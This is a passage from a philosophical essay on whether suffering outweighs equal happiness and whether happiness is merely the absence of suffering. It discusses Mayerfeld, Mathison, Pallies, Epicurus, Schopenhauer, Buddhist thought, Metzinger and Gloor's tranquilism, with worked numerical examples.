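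We should ask whether a patient who has both a painful operation and a blissful one has a better or worse life than a patient who has neither. Someone who answers "worse" has some evidence that a pain counts for more than an equal pleasure. But few people will be as sure of this answer as they are of their dread of the painful operation.

Mathison also considers whether loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, could explain Mayerfeld's argument about the future. He doubts it, because forfeiting future pleasure and facing future pain are both losses.

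### Taking each side alone

Because of the difference in range, Mathison prefers a test that does not compare pleasures with pains. We consider how quickly the badness of pain grows with its intensity, do the same for the goodness of pleasure, and then see whether the two grow in the same way.

Mayerfeld thinks the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. He would rather have far more than four hours of serious, fairly intense suffering than one hour of suffering four times as intense. He also thinks twelve hours of severe torture would contain worse suffering than an entire bleak life. The person living that life has no close companions, nothing to amuse her, no sense of accomplishment and no recognition from others, though some material security, stoicism and self-esteem limit her misery. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie similarly thinks it is more important to reduce a person's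 intense suffering slightly than to reduce their mild suffering by a larger amount.

Sixty years of bleakness, at sixteen waking hours a day, is about 350,000 hours, or about 29,000 times as long as the twelve hours of torture. If the badness of suffering were its intensity times its duration, the torture would be worse only if it were more than about 29,000 times as intense as the bleakness. Anyone who agrees with Mayerfeld that the torture is worse, but finds that figure too high, should conclude that badness grows faster than intensity.

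Mathison applies the same test to happiness. He thinks four hours of a pleasure, or not much more, would equal one hour of a pleasure four times as intense. He then compares twelve hours of the most intense pleasure imaginable with a lifetime of mild pleasures, such as back rubs, films and good but not great meals. If the value of pleasure rose with intensity as steeply as the badness of pain does, the twelve hours would be better than an almost unlimited amount of mild pleasure. He thinks the twelve hours would not be better than even a lifetime of mild pleasure, and concludes that happiness and suffering are asymmetrical.

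The examples of torture and euphoria do not avoid the difference in range as well as this suggests. Suppose that the badness of pain and the goodness of pleasure grow in the same way, as the square of intensity. Suppose also that euphoria is 10 times as intense as a back rub, while torture is 200 times as intense as bleakness, because pains can be more intense than pleasures. An hour of euphoria is then as good as 100 hours of back rubs, so twelve hours are as good as 1,200, which is far less than a lifetime. An hour of torture is as bad as 40,000 hours of bleakness, so twelve hours are as bad as 480,000, which is more than a lifetime. Someone who believed in equal weight could therefore agree with Mayerfeld about the torture and with Mathison about the euphoria.

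A better test would use the same ratio of intensities for pains and pleasures, and stay within a range that pleasures can reach. The comparison of feelings with others four times as intense comes close to this. Whether badness grows faster than goodness therefore depends on judgements about moderate feelings, such as whether an hour of bad toothache is worse than four hours of a dull ache, and whether an hour of delight is better than four hours of mild contentment. These cases are less striking than torture, and people may disagree about them.

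Another weakness of judgements about torture is that hardly anyone who makes them has experienced it. Mathison thinks this makes them less precise but does not seriously undermine them, since people can at least learn that such suffering exists. *Pessimism about the Future* gives reasons to think that even experience might not be enough. Sidgwick found it easier to recall the unpleasantness of expecting to be seasick than the nausea itself. The writer Harriet Martineau suffered excruciating pain from a tumour, and reported that a few hours after an attack she could remember only that it had happened. Torture also involves terror, humiliation and despair, which makes it harder to say how many times more intense it is than bleakness. If people cannot imagine or remember agony, they may underestimate how bad it is. But they may equally be underestimating only its intensity, which would be no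 reason to think its badness grows faster than its intensity.

### Curves and units

Suppose that the badness of pain does grow faster than its intensity. To use invented numbers, let an hour of pleasure at intensity i have a goodness of i, and let an hour of pain at the same intensity have a badness of i to the power 1.5. An hour of pain at 10 then has a badness of about 31.6, and an hour at 20 has a badness of about 89.4, so doubling the intensity makes the pain about 2.8 times as bad. Balancing the milder pain takes about 3.2 hours of pleasure at 10, while balancing the stronger pain takes about 4.5 hours of pleasure at 20.

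Under this formula, small reductions in severe pain are worth more than larger reductions in mild pain, as McKerlie thinks. Reducing an hour of pain from 20 to 18 is worth about 13.1, whereas reducing an hour of pain from 5 to 2 is worth about 8.4.

The trade ratios of 3.2 and 4.5 depend on the unit of intensity, which is arbitrary. We could measure the same two pains in a unit one tenth as large, as we might measure a length in millimetres instead of centimetres, or in a unit ten times as large. If we keep the formula the same, we get different answers:

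| Intensity of the two pains | Cost of an hour of each | Hours of equally intense pleasure needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 31.6 and 89.4 | 3.2 and 4.5 |
| 100 and 200 | 1,000 and 2,828 | 10 and 14.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2.8 | 1 and 1.4 |

Whatever unit we use for intensity, the stronger pain is 2.8 times as bad as the milder one and takes 1.4 times as many hours of equally intense pleasure to balance. The number of hours for each pain, however, depends on the unit. To calculate it, we need to know the intensity at which an hour of pain balances an hour of equally intense pleasure. If we call that intensity b, the badness of an hour of pain at intensity i is i × √(i/b). In the examples above, b is implicitly 1.

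This means that testing pain and pleasure separately can show that their curves have different shapes, but not that a pain counts for more than an equal pleasure. Suppose the best pleasures have an intensity of 20 and the break-even intensity is 25. An hour of pain at intensity 16 then has a badness of only 12.8, while an hour of pleasure at 16 has a goodness of 16. Every possible pleasure would be better than an equally intense pain is bad, even though the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity and the goodness of pleasure does not.

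To draw that conclusion, we need to compare at least one pleasure with one pain. If a mild pain is at least as bad as an equally mild pleasure is good, and badness grows faster than goodness as the feelings get stronger, then every stronger pain is worse than an equal pleasure is good. Mild feelings are also the easiest to match, as with Mathison's coffee and cough syrup, but a mistake about the neutral point distorts comparisons between them the most.

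G. E. Moore suggested a different curve. According to Mathison, Moore thought that each equal increase in the intensity of a pleasure adds less value than the last. Moore was writing about impartial value, but the same could be true of value for the person. Suppose that the value of an hour of pleasure is the square root of its intensity, and that the badness of an hour of pain equals its intensity. An hour of pleasure at intensity 10 is then worth about 3.2, so it takes about 3.2 hours of that pleasure to balance an hour of pain at 10. At 20, it takes about 4.5 hours. These ratios are the same as before, but here the goodness of pleasure grows more slowly as its intensity rises, while the badness of pain grows in proportion to its intensity.

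Trades between equally intense pleasures and pains therefore cannot show which of the two curves is bent, but comparing pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures can. If the badness of pain grows as the power 1.5, an hour of pain at 20 is as bad as 2.8 hours at 10, but on the Moorean curve it is only as bad as two hours. An hour of pleasure at 20 is as good as two hours at 10 if value is proportional to intensity, but only as good as 1.4 hours on the Moorean curve. Both curves might be bent, in which case an hour of pain at 10 would take ten hours of equally intense pleasure to balance, and an hour at 20 would take twenty. Mathison says most hedonists think the value of pleasure is proportional to its intensity. He does not try to decide between them and Moore, since happiness and suffering are asymmetrical on either view if the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity.

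### Whether the extra badness is in the pain itself

Mayerfeld and Mathison think pain is worse in itself than an equal pleasure is good. The philosopher Daniel Pallies accepts that episodes of pain lower well-being more than equal amounts of pleasure raise it, but explains this differently. In *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2025), he argues that pains are also bad for people because of their short-term effects. A pain is partly self-defeating, because it motivates a person to do something while distracting them from doing it. For example, a man with a severe toothache badly wants to see a dentist, but the toothache makes it hard for him to look up the number and follow what the receptionist says.

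Pallies thinks some pleasures are self-defeating too. A novelist might be so excited about how well a chapter is going that she cannot concentrate on finishing it. He argues that self-defeat is nearly unavoidable in any system whose function is to alert people to problems and direct them to solutions. An alarm has to be hard to ignore, and that makes it hard to think about anything else.

If Pallies's explanation is complete, the difference in weight applies to episodes of pain together with their immediate effects, and an hour of pain may be no worse in itself than an hour of equally intense pleasure is good. The asymmetry would then disappear under Woodard's definition of a bad, which counts only the difference that a feature makes in itself. In practice, it would still make sense for people to give extra weight to pain, since most pains disrupt something, but how much would depend on the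 circumstances.

One test of Pallies's explanation is a patient lying in bed with nothing to do, who has few plans for a moderate pain to disrupt. If her pain still seems worse for her than an equal pleasure would be good, the explanation does not account for all of the asymmetry. Torture is a harder case. The victim is helpless, so the pain cannot prevent him from doing anything to end it, yet few people would think this makes the torture any less bad. A defender of the explanation could reply that torture also destroys the victim's ability to think about anything he cares about, or that the pain is bad mainly because it is so intense. Both replies avoid giving pain extra weight in itself, but they do not show that it has none.

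### The case for equal weight

Believers in symmetry include Sidgwick, J. J. C. Smart, Peter Singer and Torbjörn Tännsjö. They have seldom argued for it at length, but the material above supports a reasonable case. Suffering and joy seem to have matching parts, and Tomasik lists several. People form strong memories of both traumatic and joyful events. They try to escape pain and prolong pleasure. They think "This is awful!" about one and "This is wonderful!" about the other, and plan how to stop the first and continue the second. If each part of a pain has an equally strong counterpart in a pleasure, someone who thinks the pain counts for more has to explain where the extra badness comes from.

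Believers in symmetry can also point out that pleasure and pain seem to lie on a continuum, as in the bread example from *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*. This is a reason to think the two are comparable, but not that they have equal weight. Temperature is also a continuum, yet cooling a plant by ten degrees can kill it even if warming it by ten degrees would barely help.

Their best argument is that they can explain the apparent evidence that pain has extra weight without assuming that it does. The difference in range explains why no joy seems to make up for agony, and the bias towards the future explains why dread is stronger than disappointment. Pallies's explanation covers many everyday pains. If we need all these explanations anyway, the extra weight is unnecessary. Each explanation is plausible but covers only part of the evidence. The extra weight would be more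 credible if people still thought a pain worse than an equal pleasure is good when both were moderate, the pain disrupted nothing, and people ignored the timing.

Someone who thinks that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity can still think pain and pleasure are symmetrical, if the goodness of pleasure grows in the same way. Mathison denies that it does, because he would not prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasure. Dostoevsky evidently disagreed, since he reportedly said that a few seconds of the joy he felt before his seizures were worth ten years of life. People who have never felt such joy may undervalue it, just as people who have never been tortured may underestimate how bad torture is.

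### The evolutionary objection

Critics of the asymmetry also argue that evolution has made people's intuitions unreliable. Because an animal can lose more offspring in one event than it can gain, natural selection would have favoured animals that felt pain more strongly than pleasure and cared more about avoiding it. Tomasik, in *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, reports that people often make this kind of objection to him. His strongest reason for giving priority to preventing suffering is his feeling that no positive good can compare to the horror of extreme suffering. His critics reply that he would feel differently if humans could be as happy as they can be miserable.

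The strength of the objection depends on what evolution is supposed to have skewed. If it made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, people are right to fear agony more than they desire bliss, but their fear is not evidence about pains and pleasures of equal intensity. If it made pains feel worse than equally intense pleasures feel good, the difference in weight is real, at least for human beings, since people's welfare depends on the feelings they actually have. The intuition is mistaken only if evolution made people judge pains to be worse for them than they are, and this is the version of the objection that threatens Mayerfeld's conclusion.

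Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers whether the evolutionary premise might be false, because a powerful man could have had so many children that large gains mattered more than death. Vinding is not wholly convinced, since having many children takes continual effort, whereas a single death is always a severe loss. He puts more weight on reports from people who have compared intense pleasures with milder pains. Anthony DiGiovanni, for example, says that suffering still seems to him to have moral priority when the happiness is clearly more intense.

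DiGiovanni's report is a good reply to the claim that people believe in the asymmetry only because they compare the worst pains with weaker pleasures. It is a less effective reply to the claim that evolution biased their judgement, because someone who overestimates the badness of every pain would also think that a mild pain outweighs a strong pleasure. His intuition is also about moral priority, so a person could share it without thinking that pain has extra weight in the sufferer's own life.

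Vinding also denies that uncertainty favours symmetry. Most people have never come close to either the greatest possible pleasure or the worst possible suffering, so they might be underestimating both. He adds that evolution may have biased people the other way, towards believing that the happiness in life makes up for the suffering. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, he suggests that people have an "existence bias", which makes them want to go on living almost no matter what and would encourage this belief. People are also used to positive and negative numbers, and may apply them to feelings without asking whether they fit.

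Existence bias seems more relevant to whether life is worth living than to the weight of an hour's pain. A person who strongly wanted to stay alive could consistently believe that pain counts double, if he thought his life contained enough pleasure. The habit of using positive and negative numbers is more relevant, because it could lead people to assume that a pain of 10 cancels a pleasure of 10 without comparing them. Neither Vinding nor his opponents have measured how much these biases affect people's judgements. Until someone does, the evolutionary objection is a reason to be less confident that pain has extra weight, though the possible biases on the other side also make it less certain that it has none.

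## Whether happiness is only the absence of suffering

Philosophers who argue about the relative weight of pleasure and pain assume that pleasure is a feeling in its own right, with an intensity that a pain could match. Philosophers in an older tradition hold that happiness is only the absence of suffering, as darkness is the absence of light. If they are right, suffering and happiness differ in kind, since only suffering is a feeling in its own right, and the P in Sidgwick's P − S is always zero.

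### Epicurus on the limit of pleasure

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, is often counted among those who think happiness is only the absence of suffering, though his view was more complicated. He thought pleasure was the highest good. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, which survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (translated 1925), he explains that by pleasure he means "the absence of pain in the body and of trouble in the soul". His *Principal Doctrines* include the maxim that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain has gone. After that, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. A plain meal therefore gives as much pleasure as an expensive one, provided that both remove the pain of hunger.

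Epicurus also distinguished pleasures of rest from pleasures of motion, which scholars call static and kinetic. Peace of mind and freedom from pain are static pleasures, while joy and delight are kinetic. In Cicero's *De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum*, a dialogue from the first century BC, an Epicurean called Torquatus explains the difference using thirst. Drinking when thirsty is a kinetic pleasure, and having quenched the thirst is a static one. Torquatus insists that the static pleasure of feeling no pain is the most intense pleasure possible.

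Cicero's Torquatus argues that release from pain is gratifying, that whatever gratifies is a pleasure, and that the complete removal of pain is therefore a pleasure. He also reports Epicurus's conclusion that there is no neutral state between pleasure and pain. But the argument shows only that becoming free of pain is pleasant. Someone whose headache stopped a month ago is still free of it but no longer feels the relief.

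Scholars disagree about what Epicurus meant by kinetic pleasure. In *Epicurean Happiness* (2012), Konstan rejects the account that Cicero has Torquatus give, which he once accepted. He thinks the pleasure of a half-eaten meal is already static, because it comes from the part of the stomach that is full, while the empty part still hurts. In his view, kinetic pleasures are extras, such as sweet smells, delicious tastes and music, that satisfy no lack. *Epicurus' "Kinetic" and "Katastematic" Pleasures. A Reappraisal* (2015) similarly treats kinetic pleasures as unnecessary and unrelated to removing pain. If this reading is right, Epicurus accepted that some pleasures relieve no pain, and denied only that they make an untroubled person better off.

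Epicurus thought happiness was something positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him describes static pleasure, the state of being free from pain, as a form of pleasure in its own right. He considered this state the greatest pleasure, whereas Sidgwick considered it neutral.

Ancient critics of Epicurus thought he had mistaken a neutral state for pleasure. The Cyrenaics, a rival school who valued the pleasures of the moment, held that pleasure and pain are both motions. According to Diogenes Laertius, they compared a person without pain to someone asleep, and said that the removal of pain is no more a pleasure than the absence of pleasure is a pain. Cicero claims that a great many people feel neither pleasure nor pain, including himself and Torquatus, the Epicurean in his dialogue, as they talk. He asks Torquatus whether a man who is not thirsty, and mixes a drink for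 someone else, feels the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it. Torquatus doesn't answer, but complains about quibbling and asks to go back to making speeches.

He could have answered better by saying that the man mixing the drink already has what the thirsty man will have after drinking, and that the thirsty man's pleasure is more vivid only because he is still partly in pain. On this answer, a pleasure's vividness is a poor guide to how good it is. But the answer makes some ordinary behaviour look foolish. A walker may skip a drinking fountain an hour before reaching the pub because the beer will taste better if she is thirsty. If nothing is better than being free of thirst, she has put up with an hour of discomfort and gained nothing.

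### Schopenhauer's argument

Arthur Schopenhauer went further than Epicurus in *The World as Will and Representation*, first published in 1818. Gallegos, in *The Negative Ontology of Happiness*, translates and defends the main passages. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every pleasure is the satisfaction of a desire, and never arises by itself.
2. To desire something is to feel the lack of it, and a felt lack is a pain.
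3. Satisfaction ends the desire, and the pleasure ends with it.
4. Pleasure is therefore never more than release from a pain.

Schopenhauer supports this with several observations. People feel a lack directly, but appreciate its satisfaction only by remembering the lack. They take their health for granted until they lose it, and they enjoy looking back on hardships they have overcome. Satisfaction does not last either, because a new desire soon replaces the old one, and if none does, people get bored. Schopenhauer regards boredom as a serious form of suffering, which drives people who have everything they need to look for ways to kill time. He concludes that life swings between pain and boredom.

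The second premise seems false of many desires. Someone who smells dinner cooking and knows it is ten minutes away may enjoy her appetite. Epicurus himself said that some desires cause no pain when they go unsatisfied. Gallegos counts all striving as suffering, alongside pain and boredom, which makes the premise true by definition. But under that definition a child happily looking forward to a holiday is suffering, and the conclusion that pleasure only relieves "suffering" is much less surprising than it sounded.

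Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A fire needs fuel and goes out when the fuel is used up, but it is not the absence of fuel. Pleasure could likewise depend on a desire and end with it, yet still be a positive feeling while it lasted. Gallegos anticipates the objection that Schopenhauer has only explained how happiness works. He replies with the example of a man who feels uncomfortable when alone and concludes that a thing called "no-people" is causing his discomfort. "No-people" is only a lack of people, and Gallegos thinks "happiness" names a lack too.

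The example better supports his opponents. The man's discomfort exists even if "no-people" does not. Similarly, a person whose toothache stops is glad about an absence, but she still feels the gladness. Gallegos himself points out that a reaction is different from the thing it is a reaction to. Schopenhauer's appeal to memory has the same difficulty. It explains why the joy of recovering from an illness fades although the illness stays away, but only by making joy an awareness of the change, which is itself a state of mind.

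This leaves the weaker claim that people can be happy only if they have first suffered. Gallegos illustrates it with a dollar lying in the street, which might delight a poor man but leave a rich man unmoved. Need can clearly increase the pleasure money brings, but to show that pleasure always depends on need, Gallegos would have to rule out all the pleasures that seem to arise without it.

### The ending of dukkha

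Buddhist texts contain the best-known account of well-being as the absence of suffering. The Pāli word *dukkha* covers pain, distress and the general unsatisfactoriness of life. According to the Buddha's Four Noble Truths, dukkha arises from craving and ends when craving ends. The philosopher Daniel Breyer interprets the Pāli tradition as holding that well-being consists in the ending of dukkha, and that other things are good for people only if they help to end it. The economist Serge-Christoph Kolm, whom Contestabile (2014) quotes in *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, says more tentatively that Buddhism "may be a kind of negative welfarism", since it advocates minimizing dukkha rather than maximizing its opposite, *sukha*.

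Gallegos interprets the Buddha differently. He thinks the Buddhist claim is that all life involves suffering because happiness does not last, which he considers much less extreme than Schopenhauer's claim that happiness is never anything positive. Schopenhauer said he had reached his view when few accounts of Buddhism were available in Europe. If Gallegos is right, then on the Buddhist view a pleasant afternoon is a real pleasure, and the trouble is that people cling to it. This is a reason not to build one's life around pleasure, but it is no evidence that pleasure is only the absence of suffering. Breyer's interpretation is compatible with this, since a feeling can be real without being good for the person in itself.

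Interpretations of nirvana, the state in which craving has ended, also differ. Contestabile says people can experience the complete elimination of desire in meditation as an immense liberation. He adds that some forms of Buddhism adopted the Hindu idea of Brahman, a perfect and impersonal existence from which living things come and to which they return. Hindu texts describe Brahman as bliss. Many Buddhists would reject the comparison with Brahman, because the teaching that there is no permanent self is a main difference between Buddhism and Hinduism. If nirvana is blissful, the best state contains something positive. If it is only the end of dukkha, it is hard to see why it would be better than never having existed, and Contestabile says some forms of Buddhism do regard non-existence as a perfect state.

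Contestabile argues for having few desires because, in his view, only the degree to which people satisfy their desires matters. Children do not miss the sexual pleasures of adults, and most people do not miss the ecstasy of heroin. Suppose one person satisfies eight of her ten desires and another satisfies both of his two. He has satisfied 100 per cent and she has satisfied 80, so he is better off by this measure. For a monk with no desires, the percentage is undefined. If we count unsatisfied desires instead, the monk ties with the man who has two. If we count satisfied desires, the woman comes first with eight and the monk comes last. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, who thinks the Buddha supports his view, holds that only unsatisfied desires matter. We cannot settle by arithmetic whether he is right, and someone who thinks satisfaction is a positive good will choose a different count.

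### Pleasures that follow no felt lack

Before Epicurus was born, Plato replied to an earlier version of the view that pleasure is only the end of pain. In *The Republic*, Socrates observes that sick people call health the greatest pleasure, though they did not notice this when they were well. He also accepts that most of the strongest bodily pleasures are reliefs from pain. But he compares people who mistake relief for pure pleasure to someone who climbs from a low place to a middle one and thinks he is at the top because he has never seen anything higher.

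Socrates' counterexample is the pleasure of smell. A scent can suddenly give great pleasure to someone who was not in pain, and leave no pain when it goes. In Plato's *Philebus*, he adds beautiful colours and shapes, clear musical tones and learning. Warren (2010), in *Plato on the Pleasures*, explains that Socrates is looking for pleasures that need not come before or after pain. Learning qualifies because forgetting does not hurt in itself, although a person may be upset later when he needs what he has forgotten.

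In *Philebus*, Plato says that these pleasures satisfy a lack that is "unfelt and painless", while the satisfaction is felt. He also says that large changes in the body cause pleasure or pain, while small ones go unnoticed. A body might therefore run down too slowly for anyone to feel it, then recover quickly enough for the recovery to be pleasant. Even if every pleasure restored something in this way, Schopenhauer would be wrong, because his argument depends on the lack being painful.

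Music gives a similar example. Suppose a woman is washing up when a neighbour starts to play a piano piece she has never heard, and she is delighted. Her delight cannot be the end of a longing for the piece, because she did not know it existed. If she had instead waited all year for a concert, her pleasure might partly be the end of her longing.

Her case also helps separate Schopenhauer's claim from Epicurus's. If she is calm and comfortable both before the music begins and while it plays, she suffers in neither state. Yet the two states feel different, so her delight must be something positive, and Schopenhauer is wrong. Epicurus can accept this, but he would say that the music has varied her pleasure without increasing it, and that she is no better off. To refute him, we would have to show that delight is better for her than calm, not just that she enjoys it. If she would choose an hour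 of calm with music over an equally calm hour without it, this is some evidence that the music is good for her. Epicurus could reply that she was missing nothing without it. Modern tranquilists, who think an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for change, give much the same reply.

Gallegos agrees that laughing at something funny does not seem to relieve any need, and says that a person can appreciate art without any suffering or happiness. He concludes that laughter and aesthetic experience are neither happiness nor suffering. This protects Schopenhauer's claim but makes it much narrower. Most people who say they want to be happy would count an evening of laughter with friends as part of that, and would not be satisfied to learn that it was a different kind of good.

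### Hidden discomfort

The usual reply to Plato's examples is that the person was suffering without realizing it. Vinding (2020) argues in *Suffering and happiness* that states we call neutral may contain worry, stress or boredom, which we overlook because we are used to them and everyone has them. When something pleasant happens, we mistake relief from these discomforts for a positive feeling. On this account, the woman at the sink was slightly bored or tense, and the music made her forget it.

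Some discomforts are hidden. People often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, and then realize that it had been bothering them. Some pleasures may also contain discomfort. The classicist John Cooper, whom Vinding cites, thinks that the intense desire in some kinetic pleasures brings stress. This seems right about a gambler's excitement as the wheel slows down, but less plausible about the pleasure of smelling lilac.

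The reply that the woman was tense is worth taking seriously only if something could count against it. If our only reason for believing this is that she enjoyed the music, then any pleasure will confirm the theory. We need evidence of her tension other than her pleasure.

One source of evidence is her own memory. If the music relieved a discomfort, the contrast should have shown her what she had been feeling, as the silence does when the refrigerator stops. People do sometimes say, "I hadn't realized how tense I was." If she thinks back carefully and still finds nothing, that is evidence against hidden discomfort, though not conclusive, since memory for mild feelings is unreliable. If a defender insists that she could not have noticed the discomfort even in principle, it is doubtful that the discomfort was suffering at all, since suffering is something people feel and this discomfort made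 no difference to how she felt.

If pleasure is only relief, it cannot be greater than the discomfort it removes. If the music improves how she feels by ten units, she must have been at −10 or lower while she washed up. People can easily overlook mild discomfort but usually notice strong discomfort, so the reply is quite plausible for a pleasant cup of tea and much less so for great joy. Some people feel ecstasy before an epileptic seizure, and the reply implies that they were in agony just beforehand without noticing.

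If happiness is only the absence of suffering, people with the most suffering to relieve should also get the most pleasure from a given treat, and people with the least should get almost none. Depression seems to be a counterexample, since depressed people often stop enjoying the music and food they used to love. Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that the music fails to relieve their suffering, just as a painkiller may fail to work, so depression is weak evidence either way. Very calm people would make a better test. If experienced meditators who report no tension or boredom still enjoyed an unexpected tune, their enjoyment would be hard to explain as relief. Evidence that the brain produces relief and enjoyment in different ways would also count against the view.

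The same reply could be used to argue that suffering is only the absence of happiness. Someone could claim that everybody has a constant background of contentment, which they overlook because they are used to it, and that pain only interrupts it. Nobody with a burned hand would believe this, because a burn plainly feels like something. Delight plainly does too, and unless defenders of the absence view can explain why we should trust the first impression and not the second, their case is no better than the reverse one.

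### What would follow if the view were true

If happiness were only the absence of suffering, making people happier would mean reducing their suffering, and the two goods would be fully comparable. A person's welfare would depend only on how much they suffered. Suppose a concert reduces one person's boredom from 4 to 1, and a dentist reduces another's toothache from 10 to 7. Each removes three units of suffering, so they do equal good if the badness of suffering is proportional to its intensity.

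If badness grows faster than intensity, the dentist does more good than the concert. For example, if badness is intensity to the power 1.5, the concert, which lowers suffering from intensity 4 to 1, does 8 − 1 = 7 units of good, and the dentist, who lowers it from 10 to 7, does about 31.6 − 18.5 = 13.1. The two are still just as easy to compare, because both are amounts of suffering removed. Nobody has to decide how much more a pain weighs than an equal pleasure, because on this view pleasure is only the absence of suffering. The oldest argument that suffering and happiness differ in kind would therefore make them easier to compare.

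In practice, this view would differ from the symmetrical one mainly over people who are not suffering at all. Sidgwick would think a delightful evening benefits such a person, while Schopenhauer and Epicurus would think it does him no good. If the hidden-discomfort reply is right, there are very few such people, and nearly every treat relieves some discomfort. Vinding suggests that happiness and suffering can look symmetrical because adding pleasure so often reduces suffering.

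That point holds even if the absence view is false. When a health service compares a sports centre with a pain clinic, part of the centre's benefit may be relief from loneliness, stress or boredom, which counts as reducing suffering, just as the clinic's work does. Only the rest is purely a gain in happiness, and it will be larger for members who were already content when they joined.

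## Relief from misery as a change of state

A pain clinic's patients and a sports centre's contented members may gain equal amounts of welfare, but some people feel that the clinic does something more fundamental. It gets its patients out of a condition they need to escape, while the centre makes pleasant lives somewhat more pleasant. One way to put this is that relief from misery changes a person's state and gaining happiness does not.

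Taken literally, the claim that only relief from misery changes a person's state is false. A woman who goes from calm to delight has also changed state, just as a man has when his toothache stops. Philosophers with similar views tend to put them more carefully. Metzinger (2017) comes closest to the claim in *Suffering*, where he argues that suffering is not a mirror image of happiness, mainly because it involves a much greater "urgency of change".

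The claim that relief from misery is a change of state could mean that relief takes a person out of a state that is bad for them, which added happiness cannot do for someone who is not in such a state. It could mean, as Metzinger thinks, that suffering contains a felt demand for change and contentment does not. Or it could be about people who do not exist yet, since a couple who have a happy child have not moved the child out of a worse state.

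### Crossing the neutral point

When physicists talk about a change of state, they do not mean any change whatever. Ice that warms from −10 degrees to −5 is still ice, but if it goes on warming past zero it melts. Perhaps relief from misery is like melting, with the neutral point in place of the freezing point. Four changes in a person's welfare show how well this works:

| Change | Size | In a bad state before? | In a bad state after? |
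|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 to 0 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 0 to +5 | 5 | No | No |
| −1 to +1 | 2 | Yes | No |

A burn patient whose morphine takes her from −10 to −5 gets a lot of relief, but she is still in a bad state. If leaving the bad state is what matters, she has not made that change, and neither has a contented man who goes from 0 to +5 at a concert. A slightly bored man who goes from −1 to +1 by doing a crossword has made it, though he gains less than either of them.

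The answer also depends on how we divide up the relief. Suppose two tablets would each raise the patient five units. The first leaves her in a bad state and the second gets her out of it, so all the good seems to come from the second. If a nurse had one tablet and had to choose between this patient and another at −5, she would have to give it to the one in less pain. A government that judged its record by how many people it had lifted over the poverty line would have the same reason to neglect the poorest.

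Crossing the neutral point might still be important if something extra happened there. Melting a gram of ice takes about eighty times as much heat as warming a gram of water by one degree, so physicists have a good reason to treat the freezing point as special. Nothing comparable seems to happen to the man with the crossword. His boredom fades, he starts to enjoy himself, and he may not notice when the change happens.

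People can also get relief without having been in a bad state overall. If Laila's Tuesday is going well despite her broken arm, a painkiller might raise her wellbeing from +3 to +8, though she was never below zero.

A defender could stop appealing to the neutral point and say only that relief takes away something bad, while added happiness provides something good. This covers both Laila and the burn patient. But Sidgwick, who thought that removing five units of pain and adding five of pleasure do equal good, would accept this too. To disagree with him, a defender has to find a fact about life below zero that is not equally true, in reverse, of life above it. Crossing the neutral point is not such a fact, so it supports neither a difference in kind nor a difference in urgency.

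### A felt demand for change

Metzinger proposes that a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself as the one suffering, is in a state it does not want, and cannot distance itself from that state by regarding it as a mere representation in its own mind. Such a state produces an urgency of change. He says most happiness lacks this urgency because happy people do not usually have a strong preference for being happier still. He suspects that much of what we call happiness is relief from this urgency.

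Urgency comes in degrees, while reaching the neutral point does not. The burn patient's need for change is less urgent at −5 than at −10, so on this account her first tablet did her good.

Metzinger also tried to find out how many of people's moments are worth having. For a week, he and his colleagues in Mainz texted a group of advanced philosophy students ten times a day, at random times. Each time, the students recorded whether they would choose to relive the moment just before the text arrived, over and over, in an eternal afterlife. On average they chose about 31 per cent of the moments. When the researchers asked instead whether the students would like to relive the moment in this life, the figure was a little over 28 per cent.

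Metzinger calls these exploratory pilot studies and does not think the results are significant. Even a large study of this sort would not measure how urgent change is. A student waiting for a kettle to boil may not want to relive the moment or escape from it, and a common excuse among the participants was that most of their moments were neutral.

Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to build a theory of good and bad experiences based on cravings, which he defines as consciously experienced needs to change something about one's current experience. A smoker can crave a cigarette, and a walker can crave an end to the pinching of her shoes. On this theory, an experience is bad to the extent that it contains cravings, and an experience without any is as good as an experience can be. If numbers below zero measure the strength of a person's cravings, going from −10 to −5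 and going from −5 to 0 each do five units of good. Going from −1 to +1 does one unit of good, and going from 0 to +5 does none.

For Gloor, a craving is a felt need for one's present experience to be different, which makes it narrower than a desire. Someone may want a university degree after thinking about her goals without feeling any such need. Looking forward to a holiday would count as a craving on Schopenhauer's view but not on Gloor's, because the person making plans already feels good. Gloor also observes that a craving can end without being satisfied. Someone at work who longs to be at the beach may fall into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague and forget about it, and then not being there is no longer a problem for him. Gloor concludes that cravings are bad because they involve a need, whatever they are for.

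Gloor asks the reader to imagine lying half asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. The most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby, but you would have to walk through the cold for a minute to reach it. It would last two hours, after which you would go back to sleep and forget it. He allows that you might go because you have made pleasure one of your goals, or because imagining it gives you a craving. But he thinks it would also be perfectly fine to stay in bed. By Sidgwick's sums, getting up is better. If the cold is −5 per minute and the pleasure is +20, the walk subtracts 5 and the two hours of pleasure add 2,400.

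The example is attractive partly because the person in bed feels no need for anything. But suppose that unless she walks through the cold for a minute, she will wake later to two hours of agony, which she will then forget. She is just as comfortable as in the original example, yet she would be foolish to stay in bed. So her comfort when she chooses cannot be what makes it fine to turn down the pleasure. Gloor can say that the agony would be full of cravings, whereas two hours of sleep would contain none. This is consistent but relies on his theory that sleep is as good as bliss, which the example was meant to make plausible.

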